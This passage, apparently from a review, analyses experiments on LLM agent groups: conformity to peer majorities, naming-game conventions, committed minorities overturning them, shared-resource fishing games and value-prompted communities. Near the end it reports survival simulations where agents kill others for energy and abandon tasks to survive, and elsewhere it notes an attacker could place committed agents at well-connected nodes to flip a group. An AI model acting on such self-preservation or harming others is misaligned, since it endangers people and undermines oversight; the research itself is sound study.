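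The study therefore doesn't show that conformity pushes agents away from human values, though the paper says that a tipped population would deviate from them. People disagree about many of the opinion pairs, and no outside standard marks one side as the aligned answer. The study doesn't show bad conduct either, because the agents only named an opinion in square brackets and the choice had no consequences. It didn't test whether an agent would delete a file or take another's credits because 45 others had done so. A model may have a much stronger bias about such actions than about how public transport should be funded.

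*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) applies the phrase differently, to biases that interaction between models amplifies, overrides or creates where single models had none.

### Agents that know their earlier answer

Hiding an agent's own opinion from it probably makes the agent easier to sway, as it did in the one-to-one exchanges. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, kept the opinion visible by telling a model that it had previously answered "yes" or "no" to a question. They then told it what share of its ten peers had given the opposite answer and asked for a final answer. They varied the share from none to all and repeated each case 30 times.

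Again, the chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve, but the two models switched at different points. Gemini 1.5 Flash generally switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o-mini, tested on a smaller set of questions, switched at 40 to 50%, so a minority was sometimes enough.

The thresholds also depended on the direction of the change and the kind of question. On green energy, Gemini was slow to give up a "yes" about its values but quick to give up one about its feelings. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert read this as two opposite hierarchies of commitment that echo human psychology. The pattern may have a simpler explanation under the β and h model. An agent that abandons "yes" when 84.9% of its peers say "no" switches at m = −0.70, and one that abandons "no" when 63.1% say "yes" switches at m = 0.26. The midpoint is −0.22, which implies a bias of 0.22 towards "yes". Each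 switching point is 0.48 from the midpoint, and this distance is the extra majority needed to change the earlier answer, whichever it was.

| Question about | Disagreement needed to switch from "yes" | Disagreement needed to switch from "no" | Implied bias towards "yes" | Implied hold of earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 84.9% | 63.1% | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Beliefs | 68.9% | 68.1% | 0.01 | 0.37 |
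| Attitudes | 62.9% | 92.5% | −0.30 | 0.55 |

On this reading, the earlier answer has a broadly similar influence in all three rows, and most of the difference between them comes from a bias towards "yes" or "no". The wording of the questions may explain the bias. One of the attitude questions was "Is your feeling toward green energy positive because of its financial benefits?" A model that approves of green energy could well answer "no" because it rejects the stated reason or the idea that it has feelings.

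An agent that knows its own opinion can also keep a group divided. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put that same question to 100 connected agents, 80 of which started at "yes" and 20 at "no". When every agent saw every other, none of the ten runs reached agreement. The thresholds predict this, since an agent gave up "no" on that question only when 95% disagreed, and only about 80% disagreed with the minority here. When 80 agents started at "no" and 20 at "yes", the "yes" minority disappeared within about five rounds in every run, because an agent gave up "yes" when just 55% disagreed. Agents without memory could not easily stay divided like this, since they all respond to nearly the same list in the same way.

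### Agreement without influence

Agents can also agree without influencing one another. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) arranged copies of three small models on a grid. Each agent saw whether its four neighbours' states were "yes" or "no", then chose which state it would like to have. The groups often became unanimous, but the fitted bias towards one answer was far stronger than the fitted influence of neighbours, a result De Nobili calls "consensus by shared preference". If every copy would have said "yes" on its own, agreement among a hundred copies provides no more evidence than one copy's answer.

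The figures somewhat overstate the contrast. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most sociable of the three, De Nobili compares a bias of about 2.8 with a pull of 0.35, a ratio of eight to one. But 0.35 is the pull of a single neighbour. Four neighbours who agree have a combined pull of 1.4, half the strength of the bias. The bias still outweighs them, and by the fitted formula an agent whose neighbours all say "no" will say "yes" 94% of the time. In the terms used for the groups of 50, β is 1.4 and h is 2, far above the h_c of 0.11, so a group like this could never get stuck.

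Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the questions the agents were asked. Choosing a "state" has no content, so the bias that De Nobili measured may be little more than a tendency to write "yes", and changes to the prompt greatly altered the balance in preliminary trials. The comparison does show that a group staying at the opinion its model disfavours is evidence of conformity, because it could not have stayed there without influence. Ending at the favoured opinion is not enough to show conformity, since the group might have got there with no influence at all.

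### When agents give reasons

In working systems, agents usually send each other arguments as well as votes. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents, that exchanged short written messages for eight rounds. The agents, each with its own persona or area of expertise, either answered two-option mathematics problems or said whether they agreed with political statements. A fitted rule of the same kind, which combined each agent's bias with a pull from its contacts, predicted an agent's next opinion with 75 to 86% accuracy, on a measure where repeating the current opinion scores 50%. Without the pull, the rule did no better than chance for three of the four models.

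That is good evidence of peer influence, although the prompt encouraged some of it by sorting messages into those from friendly and unfriendly contacts. The rule also worked on more recent models, reaching about 80% in a mixed community of 32 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Exchanging reasons affected which side won. On the mathematics problems, majorities switched from wrong to correct more often than the reverse, and in the fitted model an agent with the correct answer had more influence than one with the wrong answer. In the groups of 50, by contrast, votes for A and B carry equal weight regardless of merit. A group that can argue about a checkable question may therefore overturn a wrong majority that would have persisted if agents could only count votes. Political statements cannot be checked in the same way, and on these El and colleagues found that majorities moved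 from left to right more often than from right to left.

### Whose opinion wins in a mixed group

When a group contains different models, some may influence the group more than others. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the content by using competing, meaningless five-letter labels, as researchers otherwise do to study neutral conventions. They put large, medium and small models from one family in a group of 24, eight of each. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. At the start, its memory contained only the label assigned to its own model. One agent at a time then said a label, and another added it to its memory.

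In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. In groups of two models, where chance would give 50%, the larger model's label won 67% of the time for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. Three models of about the same size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their contests, a fairly even split in which none clearly dominated.

This seems to conflict with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to follow the majority more closely, although the effect was strong in only one of the three families they compared. Minegishi and colleagues trace influence to how strongly a model amplifies whatever is most common in its context. In their game, the context begins full of the agent's own label, so a model that amplifies strongly keeps repeating that label while weaker models are less consistent. In the groups of 50, the context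 holds only other agents' opinions, so the same tendency makes the agent adopt the majority opinion. On this account, a strong model could keep its own position or follow the majority, depending on whose words fill its context.

The explanation is still partly conjecture. The researchers estimated each model's strength from the same runs whose winners it is supposed to explain, and have not yet measured it outside the group. Their agents also exchanged only single labels, so the result may not hold for groups in which a small model can win by giving a better reason.

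## Naming games: how chance choices become group conventions

In the groups of 50, the agents' model usually had a bias towards one side, or the researchers had set up a majority for the agents to follow. A group can also agree without a bias or an initial majority. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to pick the same name for something. No name is better than any other, so a group that settles on one has created a convention, much as a country settles on driving on the right.

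The classical naming game uses simple rule-following programs, each with a list of names that starts empty. At each step, software picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker says a name from its list, or makes one up if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both delete all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes three stages: the lists fill with different names, then begin to overlap, and finally one name takes over quickly. When any agent can meet any other, the number of interactions needed to agree on one name grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents.

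### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, *Science Advances*, 2025) replaced the simple programs with language models. At each step, software picked two agents at random from a group of 24, all running on the same model, and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent could see both players' choices and the points from its last five interactions. The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a group, so no agent had any reason to aim for group-wide agreement.

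Conventions formed with all four models tested, which were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1. Researchers usually count N interactions as one population round, and groups running every model except Llama 2 had agreed on a letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. The agents' own preferences explain part of this. Given the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because nearly every agent picks A first. But with the ten-letter list, which left out A, groups of agents running on Claude and Llama 2 still favoured some letters, even though the agents showed no significant preference in their first choice.

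### A bias that an empty memory hides

To trace where this came from, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, not significantly different from an even split. After its first interaction, the agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched its partner's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. By the third choice, M's share had risen to 56.3%.

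Much of the imbalance came from agents whose first two interactions had both failed because their partner played the other letter. Agents that had played M and then Q went back to M in 84.8% of trials, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%. M therefore appeared in more successful pairings and more memories, which made agents even more likely to choose it.

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and note that it is hard to deduce from isolated agents. But their table of probabilities describes how a single agent responds to each possible memory, so the bias was already present in the model's response to a history. A test with an empty memory misses it, but a tester could find it by giving a single agent invented memories, as with the invented lists of opinions. The group supplies the histories, and its repeated interactions amplify a modest imbalance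 until some names become the convention much more often than others.

### Do the models already know the game?

Language models have probably been trained on the long literature about naming games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply be reproducing the outcome described there. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match, and many predicted that play would converge.

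The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Every model they asked about the game answered as if it had only two players. Sticking to the first letter that works is a good strategy for two players, but it would prevent a group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different letters. Memorising how the game ends also would not explain why a group abandons its convention when a few agents persistently use another letter.

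This is a good answer to the claim that the models reproduce an outcome they already know. It doesn't rule out that they learned in training to repeat what worked and otherwise copy their partner, which may be all a group needs to converge. The reply accepts that such a habit could come from prior knowledge. For the study of drift, where the habit came from matters less than the fact that it leads agents with no initial preference to act alike.

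A more practical worry is that agents may agree because they see the same cues. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with 24 agents and ten names on 12 open-weight models. Ten of the models formed conventions, but every agent saw the names in the same order, so agents could match without learning from each other. When each agent had its own order, seven of the eight models tested still converged in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth converged in only two runs out of three, and far more slowly. Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by reshuffling the letters at every interaction.

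Small changes to the prompt could also determine whether a convention formed. Laying out the agent's persona as a table rather than a sentence cut the success rate of Phi-3 groups from 90% to zero. Llama 3.1 8B groups never formed a convention in the standard setting, but always did when their agents had a self-interested persona.

### Why neutral agents agree at all

If no agent prefers any label, it isn't obvious why a group should leave an even split. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains it with a simplified model in which each agent holds a probability for each of K labels. The speaker S draws one label at random from its probabilities x_S and says it. The listener L then moves its own probabilities towards what it heard:

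x_L ← (1 − α)x_L + αy

Here y is the message, with a 1 for the spoken label and a 0 for every other label, and α (between 0 and 1) sets how far one message moves the listener.

Suppose there are three labels, α is 0.5 and every agent is undecided, giving each label a probability of ⅓. If a speaker happens to say the first label, the listener's probabilities become (⅔, ⅙, ⅙), so it will say the first label two times out of three. Agents who hear it will treat that as evidence in turn, because they cannot tell that the original choice was random. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene spreads through a small population by chance. If speakers could send their full probabilities instead of a single label, undecided agents would stay undecided.

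Tanaka measures agreement by the polarisation U, the sum of the squares of the group's average probabilities. U is 1/K when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone uses the same label. One message moves the group's average by (α/N)(y − x_L). These moves average out to zero, so no label gains on average. But as in a random walk, the distance from the starting point tends to grow, because squared steps are never negative and cannot cancel. Having to pick one label adds this much to the expected rise in U per message:

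(α²/N²) × E[1 − ‖x_S‖²]

The term ‖x_S‖² is the sum of the squares of the speaker's probabilities, and E is the average over possible speakers. The addition is largest when speakers are undecided and is zero when they are certain. If each message contains m independently drawn labels, some of the randomness averages out and the addition shrinks by a factor of m.

Assuming that agents stay similar to one another, polarisation builds up on a time scale of mN²/α² interactions, and the time to reach a chosen level U* is

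t ≈ (mN²/α²) × ln[(1 − 1/K) / (1 − U*)]

For eight agents, one label per message, α = 0.5 and three labels, mN²/α² is 64/0.25 = 256. With U* = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(0.667/0.1) = 1.90, so the group needs about 490 interactions. At that point, roughly 95% of its choices fall on one label. Sixteen agents need about 1,940 interactions, four times as many. The fuller equations in Tanaka's appendix, which account for how agents differ from one another along the way, give about 365 interactions for the group of eight. Under these equations, doubling the group still multiplies the time by about four.

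Tanaka checked these laws with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 in groups of 2 to 32 agents, using made-up labels, a memory of ten messages and no points. The early rise in polarisation shrank roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions before agreement grew roughly as N². In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents, longer messages slowed the early rise about as predicted. The evidence is weaker than the close fits suggest, because each group size had only five runs and α was fitted to the results rather than measured independently. Runs also stopped after 30N interactions, so the average time to agreement excludes the slowest runs, which had not agreed by then.

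The N² law is also hard to reconcile with the *Science Advances* results. Under the law, the number of population rounds grows in proportion to N, so 200 agents should need about eight times as many rounds as 24. But Ashery and colleagues found that larger groups took a comparable number. Their game differed in several ways, including awarding points and having both partners remember each interaction. The models' biases probably matter too, because a bias pushes the group the same way in every interaction, whatever the group's size.

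### From luck to bias as groups grow

Chance and bias therefore compete, and the size of the group affects which one wins. Suppose there are two labels, and a speaker that is otherwise undecided says the first one 51% of the time. The strength of this tilt is b = ln(51/49), or 0.04. Random steps matter less as the group grows, while the tilt keeps its full effect. In Tanaka's approximation, the favoured label wins with probability

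1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNb/α

The table uses this 51% tilt, α = 0.5 and one label per message.

| Agents | Γ | Runs won by the favoured label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.64 | 65% |
| 24 | 1.92 | 87% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 800 | 64 | practically all |

Bias starts to outweigh luck at a group size of around N = α/(mb), or about 12 agents here. A larger α raises this threshold because each chance message has more effect.

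Tanaka saw the same change in GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won every time with 800.

The formula also gives some reason to doubt that the Llama 3.1 agents were fully neutral between Q and M. With 10,000 trials, the standard error is half a percentage point, so a significance test would miss a true preference of 51% about half the time. The table suggests that a preference this small can sway a group of 24. Some of the apparent collective bias may therefore come from a slight individual preference that the group amplified, although the gap between 84.8% and 45.1% is far too wide to explain this way.

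Ashery's team later studied group size directly in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Running thousands of live models would have cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words in all 1,365 possible states of a five-interaction memory. They then used those probabilities to run simulated agents. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but as the group grew, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100%.

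The group size needed to make the outcome certain varied enormously. Two agents were enough for Llama 3.1 70B choosing between "short" and "tall", while Alibaba's QwQ-32B needed around 10,000 for "Black" and "White". Group size could also reverse the preferred word. A lone Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Some large Llama groups never settled on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". A test on a few agents can therefore give the wrong answer about a few thousand. The words come from a benchmark of social stereotypes, but the agents used them only as labels to match, so the results don't show how a group would treat people.

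### What a single run can show

When there are few agents, a striking outcome may be luck. In the table, eight agents settle on the label they slightly disfavour in about one run out of three, and someone who saw only that run could mistake the result for a trait of the group. A few repeats don't rule out luck either. If two labels are equally likely to win, the same one will win five runs in a row one time in 16, and six in a row one time in 32, so the experimenter needs at least six unanimous runs to get below the usual 5% threshold. The same caution applies to a single run of a ten-agent town like those in *Emergence World*.

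But chance decides the outcome this easily only when agents are nearly indifferent. By the same formula, a 60% preference would win more than 99% of runs even with eight agents, though this figure is rough because the formula assumes weak preferences. A model that hardly ever steals when tested alone is far from indifferent, so this kind of luck would poorly explain a town full of agents that steal.

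Early luck can matter more if agents exaggerate what they hear. Tanaka's agents on average only match what they hear, but Minegishi and colleagues found that language models tend to amplify the majority in their memory. With that amplification, an early run of chance choices could leave a group stuck on an option its language model disfavours. The β and h model of the groups of 50 allows this outcome.

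### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group has a convention, a minority that refuses to follow it can sometimes change it. Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on Q or M, with nothing else in any agent's memory. They then added a committed minority of agents that always gave the other letter. The minority changed little when it was below a certain size, but the whole group switched when it was larger.

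The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% of the group with Llama 3, or one agent out of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. These two figures are not strictly comparable, since the Llama 3 agents played in larger groups and remembered only three interactions. In general, more committed agents were needed to displace the letter that a model's groups favoured. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. Experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25%. Of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf reports a test, seven switched at between 20 and 40%, and two did not switch even at 40%.

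Agents in all these groups were paired at random, whereas agents in working systems mostly deal with particular others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the probabilities recorded in the group-size study to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. Agreement took up to 12 times as long on the sparsest networks. Of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, only two had a different winning word on some networks.

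The position of the committed agents mattered more. On the most unequal network, where a few agents had many contacts, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, even randomly placed agents could overturn a convention in smaller numbers on networks than in fully mixed groups. With Llama, they needed larger numbers on networks when they opposed the model's favoured word. So a threshold measured with random pairing can overstate how safe a group would be on a real network, especially if an attacker can choose where to place agents.

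### Conventions as drift

Unlike the agents in the groups of 50, an agent that has joined a convention carries the change in its own memory. Llama 3.1 chooses M about half the time with an empty memory and 99.9% of the time after two matches on M. This drift is easy to undo, because clearing the memory would return the agent to an even split, and five interactions with partners who use another letter would replace everything it remembers.

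Copying is also sensible in the naming game, because agents earn points by matching, no letter is worse than another, and using any of them breaks no rule and harms nobody. The experiments show how a shared practice can arise from chance choices, but agents give up very little by joining it. They provide no evidence that a group could get its members to do something they would refuse to do alone.

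## Shared resources: whether cooperation lasts when supplies are scarce

Agents in a naming game lose nothing by going along with the group. Sharing a limited supply is harder, because an agent that holds back gives up something another agent can take. A common-pool resource, often a lake of fish in experiments, is a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that collapses if its users take too much.

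### A harvest that lasts and one that doesn't

Suppose a lake can hold K fish, and R⁺ fish remain after the day's catch. In the standard model of regrowth, the next day's stock is

R = R⁺ + r R⁺ (1 − R⁺/K)

where r is the growth rate. A few fish produce few young, and a nearly full lake has little room for more, so the stock grows fastest when the lake is half full. With K = 300 and r = 0.6, a lake left with 150 fish gains 0.6 × 150 × 0.5 = 45 overnight. Ten villagers can therefore take 45 fish a day, or 4.5 each, for as long as they like. The table shows the stock each morning if they do so, if they take 6 each instead, and if they take 4.5 each from a lake where r is only 0.2.

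| Day | 45 a day, r = 0.6 | 60 a day, r = 0.6 | 45 a day, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| 2 | 195 | 180 | 165 |
| 3 | 195 | 163 | 134 |
| 4 | 195 | 143 | 102 |
| 5 | 195 | 119 | 66 |
| 6 | 195 | 88 | 25 |
| 7 | 195 | 43 | 0 |

The slow-growing lake can supply at most 15 fish a day, so the harvest that the rich lake could sustain empties it within a week. The villagers take as many fish as they would have taken from the rich lake, but an observer who saw only the slow-growing one might conclude that scarcity had made them greedy. A collapse can happen because agents became more selfish during the run, or because they kept to a fixed strategy that a smaller supply could not sustain.

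### Telling greed from a smaller stock

The size of the catch is not enough to tell the two explanations apart when it depends on the stock as well as on the agents. With r = 0.6, a group that always catches 25% of the fish in the lake settles at about 44 fish a day, almost the best possible. With r = 0.2 and a full lake of 300, the same group catches 75 fish on the first day and 14 on the eleventh. The agents' behaviour hasn't changed, although the drop looks like reckless overfishing followed by restraint.

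A better measure is effort, the share of the available fish that an agent tries to take. Effort might still rise only because fewer fish are left. Researchers could control for this by showing copies of the agent the same standard lake every few days. Restoring the growth rate halfway through a run would show whether the higher effort outlasts the scarcity.

Groups can also ruin a shared resource without any drift. In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game* (Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues), GPT-4o-mini agents build industries and armies that wear down a shared biosphere. Each agent sees its own and its neighbours' holdings and the recent state of the biosphere, but keeps no record of its own past actions, so it cannot carry a habit from one turn to the next. Some groups with assigned strategies still destroyed the biosphere or fought until one player dominated. Groups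 did better with no assigned strategy or an explicitly sustainable one.

### From GovSim to a lake with hidden payoffs

In GovSim, an earlier test of this problem published by Piatti, Jin and colleagues in 2024, language-model agents harvested a shared resource, talked and reflected over repeated rounds. They cooperated better when the prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. This suggests that some overharvesting happened because the agents failed to work out the consequences, rather than because of greed or drift.

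GovSim gave its agents the rules linking their actions to rewards. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, kept GovSim's two measures of success but withheld the payoff rules. It tested seven models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Because the rules differ, the results don't show how these models would do on GovSim itself.

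Each round has five steps:

1. Each villager names an effort between 0 and 1. Software multiplies it by the stock and a fixed efficiency to get the catch.
2. The villager's payoff, a running total, rises by the catch and falls by a fixed amount of food. A villager whose payoff drops below zero dies.
3. Each villager reads about the efforts and payoffs of a few others and may name one to punish, which lowers that villager's payoff.
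4. Each villager rewrites its own strategy, usually a sentence or so, and proposes a policy for the village.
5. The villagers vote on the proposals, and everyone reads the winning text before choosing the next effort.

The researchers first ran the game with simple rule-following programs. When villager i meets villager k, it copies k's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ(P_k − P_i)))

where P is a villager's payoff and δ sets how much payoffs matter. A villager copies an equally rich neighbour half the time and a much richer one almost always. The language models don't use this formula. They read how others are doing and decide for themselves whether to imitate them. They also judge for themselves whether someone has broken the village policy.

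Groups were altruistic, selfish or evenly mixed, and differed only in the strategy each villager received at the start, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". The lake's growth rate was 0.6 or 0.2, and each combination of model, group and growth rate had ten runs of at most 50 rounds.

A run ended when the stock fell below a threshold or when the first villager starved, so a group could fail by fishing too much or too little. Punishment could also end a run. The appendix to the 2025 preprint by Gupta and colleagues lists a lake of 300 fish, ten agents and a penalty of 10. If the language-model runs used these values, the scarce lake could indefinitely supply at most 1.5 fish a day per villager, and one penalty equalled nearly seven days of that share. The appendix's list doesn't include how much food villagers needed each day, but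 if it was more than 1.5 fish, no strategy could have fed all ten indefinitely.

### How long the groups lasted

In the scarce lake, altruistic groups outlasted selfish ones when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o. Groups running on the four smaller models collapsed early whether they started altruistic or selfish. In the rich lake, selfish groups running on the smaller models often did better than altruistic ones, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 groups survived close to the 50-round limit, significantly longer than any others. Claude and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting strategies.

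Gupta and colleagues used statistical tests to measure how much of the variation in survival time each factor accounts for. The last row is calculated from the other figures in those tests.

| Source of variation | Scarce lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Starting group | 2% | 2% |
| Combination of model and group | 11% | 4% |
| Runs with identical settings | about 80% | about 65% |

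Telling villagers to be altruistic or selfish made little difference on average, and the effect was not statistically significant in the scarce lake. The choice of model mattered more, especially in the rich lake, which suggests that models differ in their base dispositions. But most of the variation was between runs with the same model, group and lake, so a single village's collapse is poor evidence about the effect of any of the three.

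### Voting helped more than watching neighbours

Peers can influence a villager in this game through the policy they vote for and through their efforts and payoffs, which the villager can see. Gupta and colleagues removed each of these influences in turn, then both, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Groups with neither influence lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Letting villagers see each other's efforts and payoffs raised this to only 17.6, while letting them vote on a shared policy instead raised it to 27.1.

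The paper compares several of these figures with an average of 20.98. The reported degrees of freedom imply that this average covers all four versions. If so, groups with both features lasted about 23 rounds, four fewer than groups that only voted. Seeing who was doing well may even have done harm, because a villager that overfishes looks successful until the lake runs out of fish.

In the version where groups voted but couldn't see others' results, selfish groups lasted an average of 38.2 rounds, far longer than the other groups. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. GPT-4o groups in that version averaged 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

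These comparisons are good evidence that peers affect how long a group survives, but punishment was in place throughout all of them. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off at round 15 in their rule-following programs, stocks ran down faster. That result is weak evidence about language models, which choose for themselves whom to punish.

### Did the villagers become more selfish?

The policies that villagers proposed give some evidence that they became more restrained. In examples from the rich lake, a DeepSeek-R1 group first recommended an effort of 1.0, cut this to 0.6 by round 10 and allowed 0.6 to 0.65 from round 40. GPT-4o villagers lowered theirs from 1.0 to 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.6 by round 30. The paper's text describes GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, but its own examples contradict this.

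A lower target is not necessarily drift, because the villagers wrote these policies while watching the stock and one another's payoffs. The policies stay in the villagers' context, so they could keep effort low even after the lake recovered. The experiment doesn't test this, because each lake keeps the same growth rate throughout.

Gupta and colleagues plot efficiency, which is the catch divided by the best catch the lake can sustain, rather than effort. Groups often overfished early on, and Claude and GPT-4o groups then settled at a low efficiency in the rich lake. The researchers attribute this to a conservative or altruistic bias, but overfishing could also explain it, because a nearly empty lake gives small catches. Under the regrowth formula, a group that takes 6% of the fish each day and one that takes 35% both settle at an efficiency just under 0.4, the first with about 285 fish in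 the lake each morning and the second with about 47. Each villager reports its effort as a number every round, so plotting those numbers would show whether the Claude and GPT-4o groups fished too little or too much.

### Giving a community different values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, kept supplies under the same rules and changed the agents instead. In the main version of their simulated community, CIVA, 25 residents running on GPT-4o choose among three factories with a combined capacity of 25 units a day. Each resident needs about one unit a day and starts with savings of seven to nine. A factory with n workers produces this fraction of its capacity:

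1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

Six workers produce half of what the factory could make. If the three factories were equal in size and the residents spread out evenly, each resident would earn about 0.67 units a day, too little to live on. If they merged the factories into one, each would earn almost exactly 1 unit. So the community has to coordinate before its savings run out. Residents can also send messages, give gifts, pay to create new residents, or attack. A successful attacker removes its victim and takes the victim's resources, and an attacker that fails loses nothing.

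The researchers told residents to embrace or reject one of ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. When all residents rejected benevolence or security, the population quickly collapsed. Embracing power or stimulation kept it low, while rejecting tradition led to a brief boom before the population levelled off. Conformity made almost no difference.

To measure how close a community was to collapse, Zhang and colleagues started communities at sizes from 3 to 33 residents. Each resident in these runs had a 50% chance of receiving the value prompt. They estimated two population levels, a higher one at which the community is stable and a lower one below which it tends to shrink. The gap between them is roughly the number of residents a stable community can lose before decline becomes likely.

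| Value prompt | Gap between the two levels |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 |
| Reject power | 11.2 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 |

Communities that rejected power became more fragile, even though their members weren't greedy. In one, residents opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand, and the population kept falling. Population decline therefore doesn't measure selfishness.

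The study is less clear about how many residents must hold a value before the community changes sharply. The main text reports this change at about 25% of residents for rejecting benevolence, while the appendix reports it at about 50% for benevolence in general. Each point is the average of only three runs with 15 residents. The appendix also reports that average population nearly doubled when the share of residents told to embrace benevolence rose from 75% to 100%. Yet GPT-4o already scored 5.48 out of 6 for benevolence on a values questionnaire without any prompt, and the prompt raised this only to 5.93. Because stated values changed so little, much of the jump in population may be due to chance.

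The broader pattern is better supported, because similar trends appeared with Mistral Medium 3 and benevolence had an effect in the same direction in communities of 100.

The value prompts stayed the same throughout each run, so CIVA mainly shows how agents with assigned values behave when supplies are limited, not whether scarcity changes those values. The researchers gave the models the questionnaire outside the community to check that the prompts worked. Giving it to copies of the residents early and late in a run would show whether their stated values had changed. The researchers also had GPT-5 count betrayals, acts of cooperation and other behaviour in three-day stretches of the logs, but totalled the counts for each run. Comparing early and late stretches in which residents had similar savings would help distinguish growing selfishness from a response to poverty.

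### Followers whose values did move

*How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks agents' values during a run. Seven follower agents live for 30 days in a "Valley Tribe" with limited food, where they can gather, share, form alliances, overexploit resources or rob one another. They also read daily reports about Elder Yuri, a generous role model who starts with 396 health points to their 24. Each evening, the agents reflect on the day and update numerical ratings of how much they value each kind of behaviour. Subtracting the ratings for exploitation and robbery from those for alliances and sharing gives a score from −4 (selfish) to +4 (generous).

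With GPT-4o, the average score of followers that began with selfish goals rose from −0.16 over the first five days to 0.88 over the last five. Robbery and exploitation across the tribe fell by about 65%. In a version where Yuri's generosity always failed, the selfish followers' score rose by only 0.05, according to the text, though the results table lists that figure under a different experiment. These followers also started lower, at about −0.65, so the two groups aren't evenly matched. Still, the comparison suggests that the followers copied success more than generosity.

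The main games show that selfish agents can become more generous where food is limited, at least when a rich and generous neighbour sets the example. They cannot show whether hunger makes agents selfish, because they don't vary how scarce food is. Robbery could also have fallen partly because followers that have gained food and allies have less reason to rob. The logs record each follower's health every day, so Liao and colleagues could check this by comparing early and late days on which followers were equally healthy.

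## Survival simulations: what agents do when running out means removal

In the fishing villages and factory communities, starvation mostly resulted from how the group managed its supplies. Survival simulations give each agent its own store of energy and remove any agent whose store runs out. Agents also lose energy in the towns that Akkil and colleagues ran for fifteen days. When energy is short, some agents kill others for it. Some also abandon a task that would kill them. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) conclude in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* that the agents do exhibit one.

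At least two other explanations are possible. A model may be continuing a familiar kind of story, in which starving characters fight over food, or pursuing a goal that its prompt implies. Changing the wording should remove the behaviour in either case, whereas an agent that values its own survival would carry that preference into other tasks.

### A grid with no stated goal

The simulation follows Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple programs compete for resources on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami's grid has 30 × 30 cells, and an agent sees the 5 × 5 square around it. Moving one cell uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. A cell with an energy source gives 50 units, and an agent can use 150 to create another agent. It can also message its neighbours, give them energy or attack them. A successful attack kills the target and gives the attacker its energy. Agents keep notes from only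 the last three steps.

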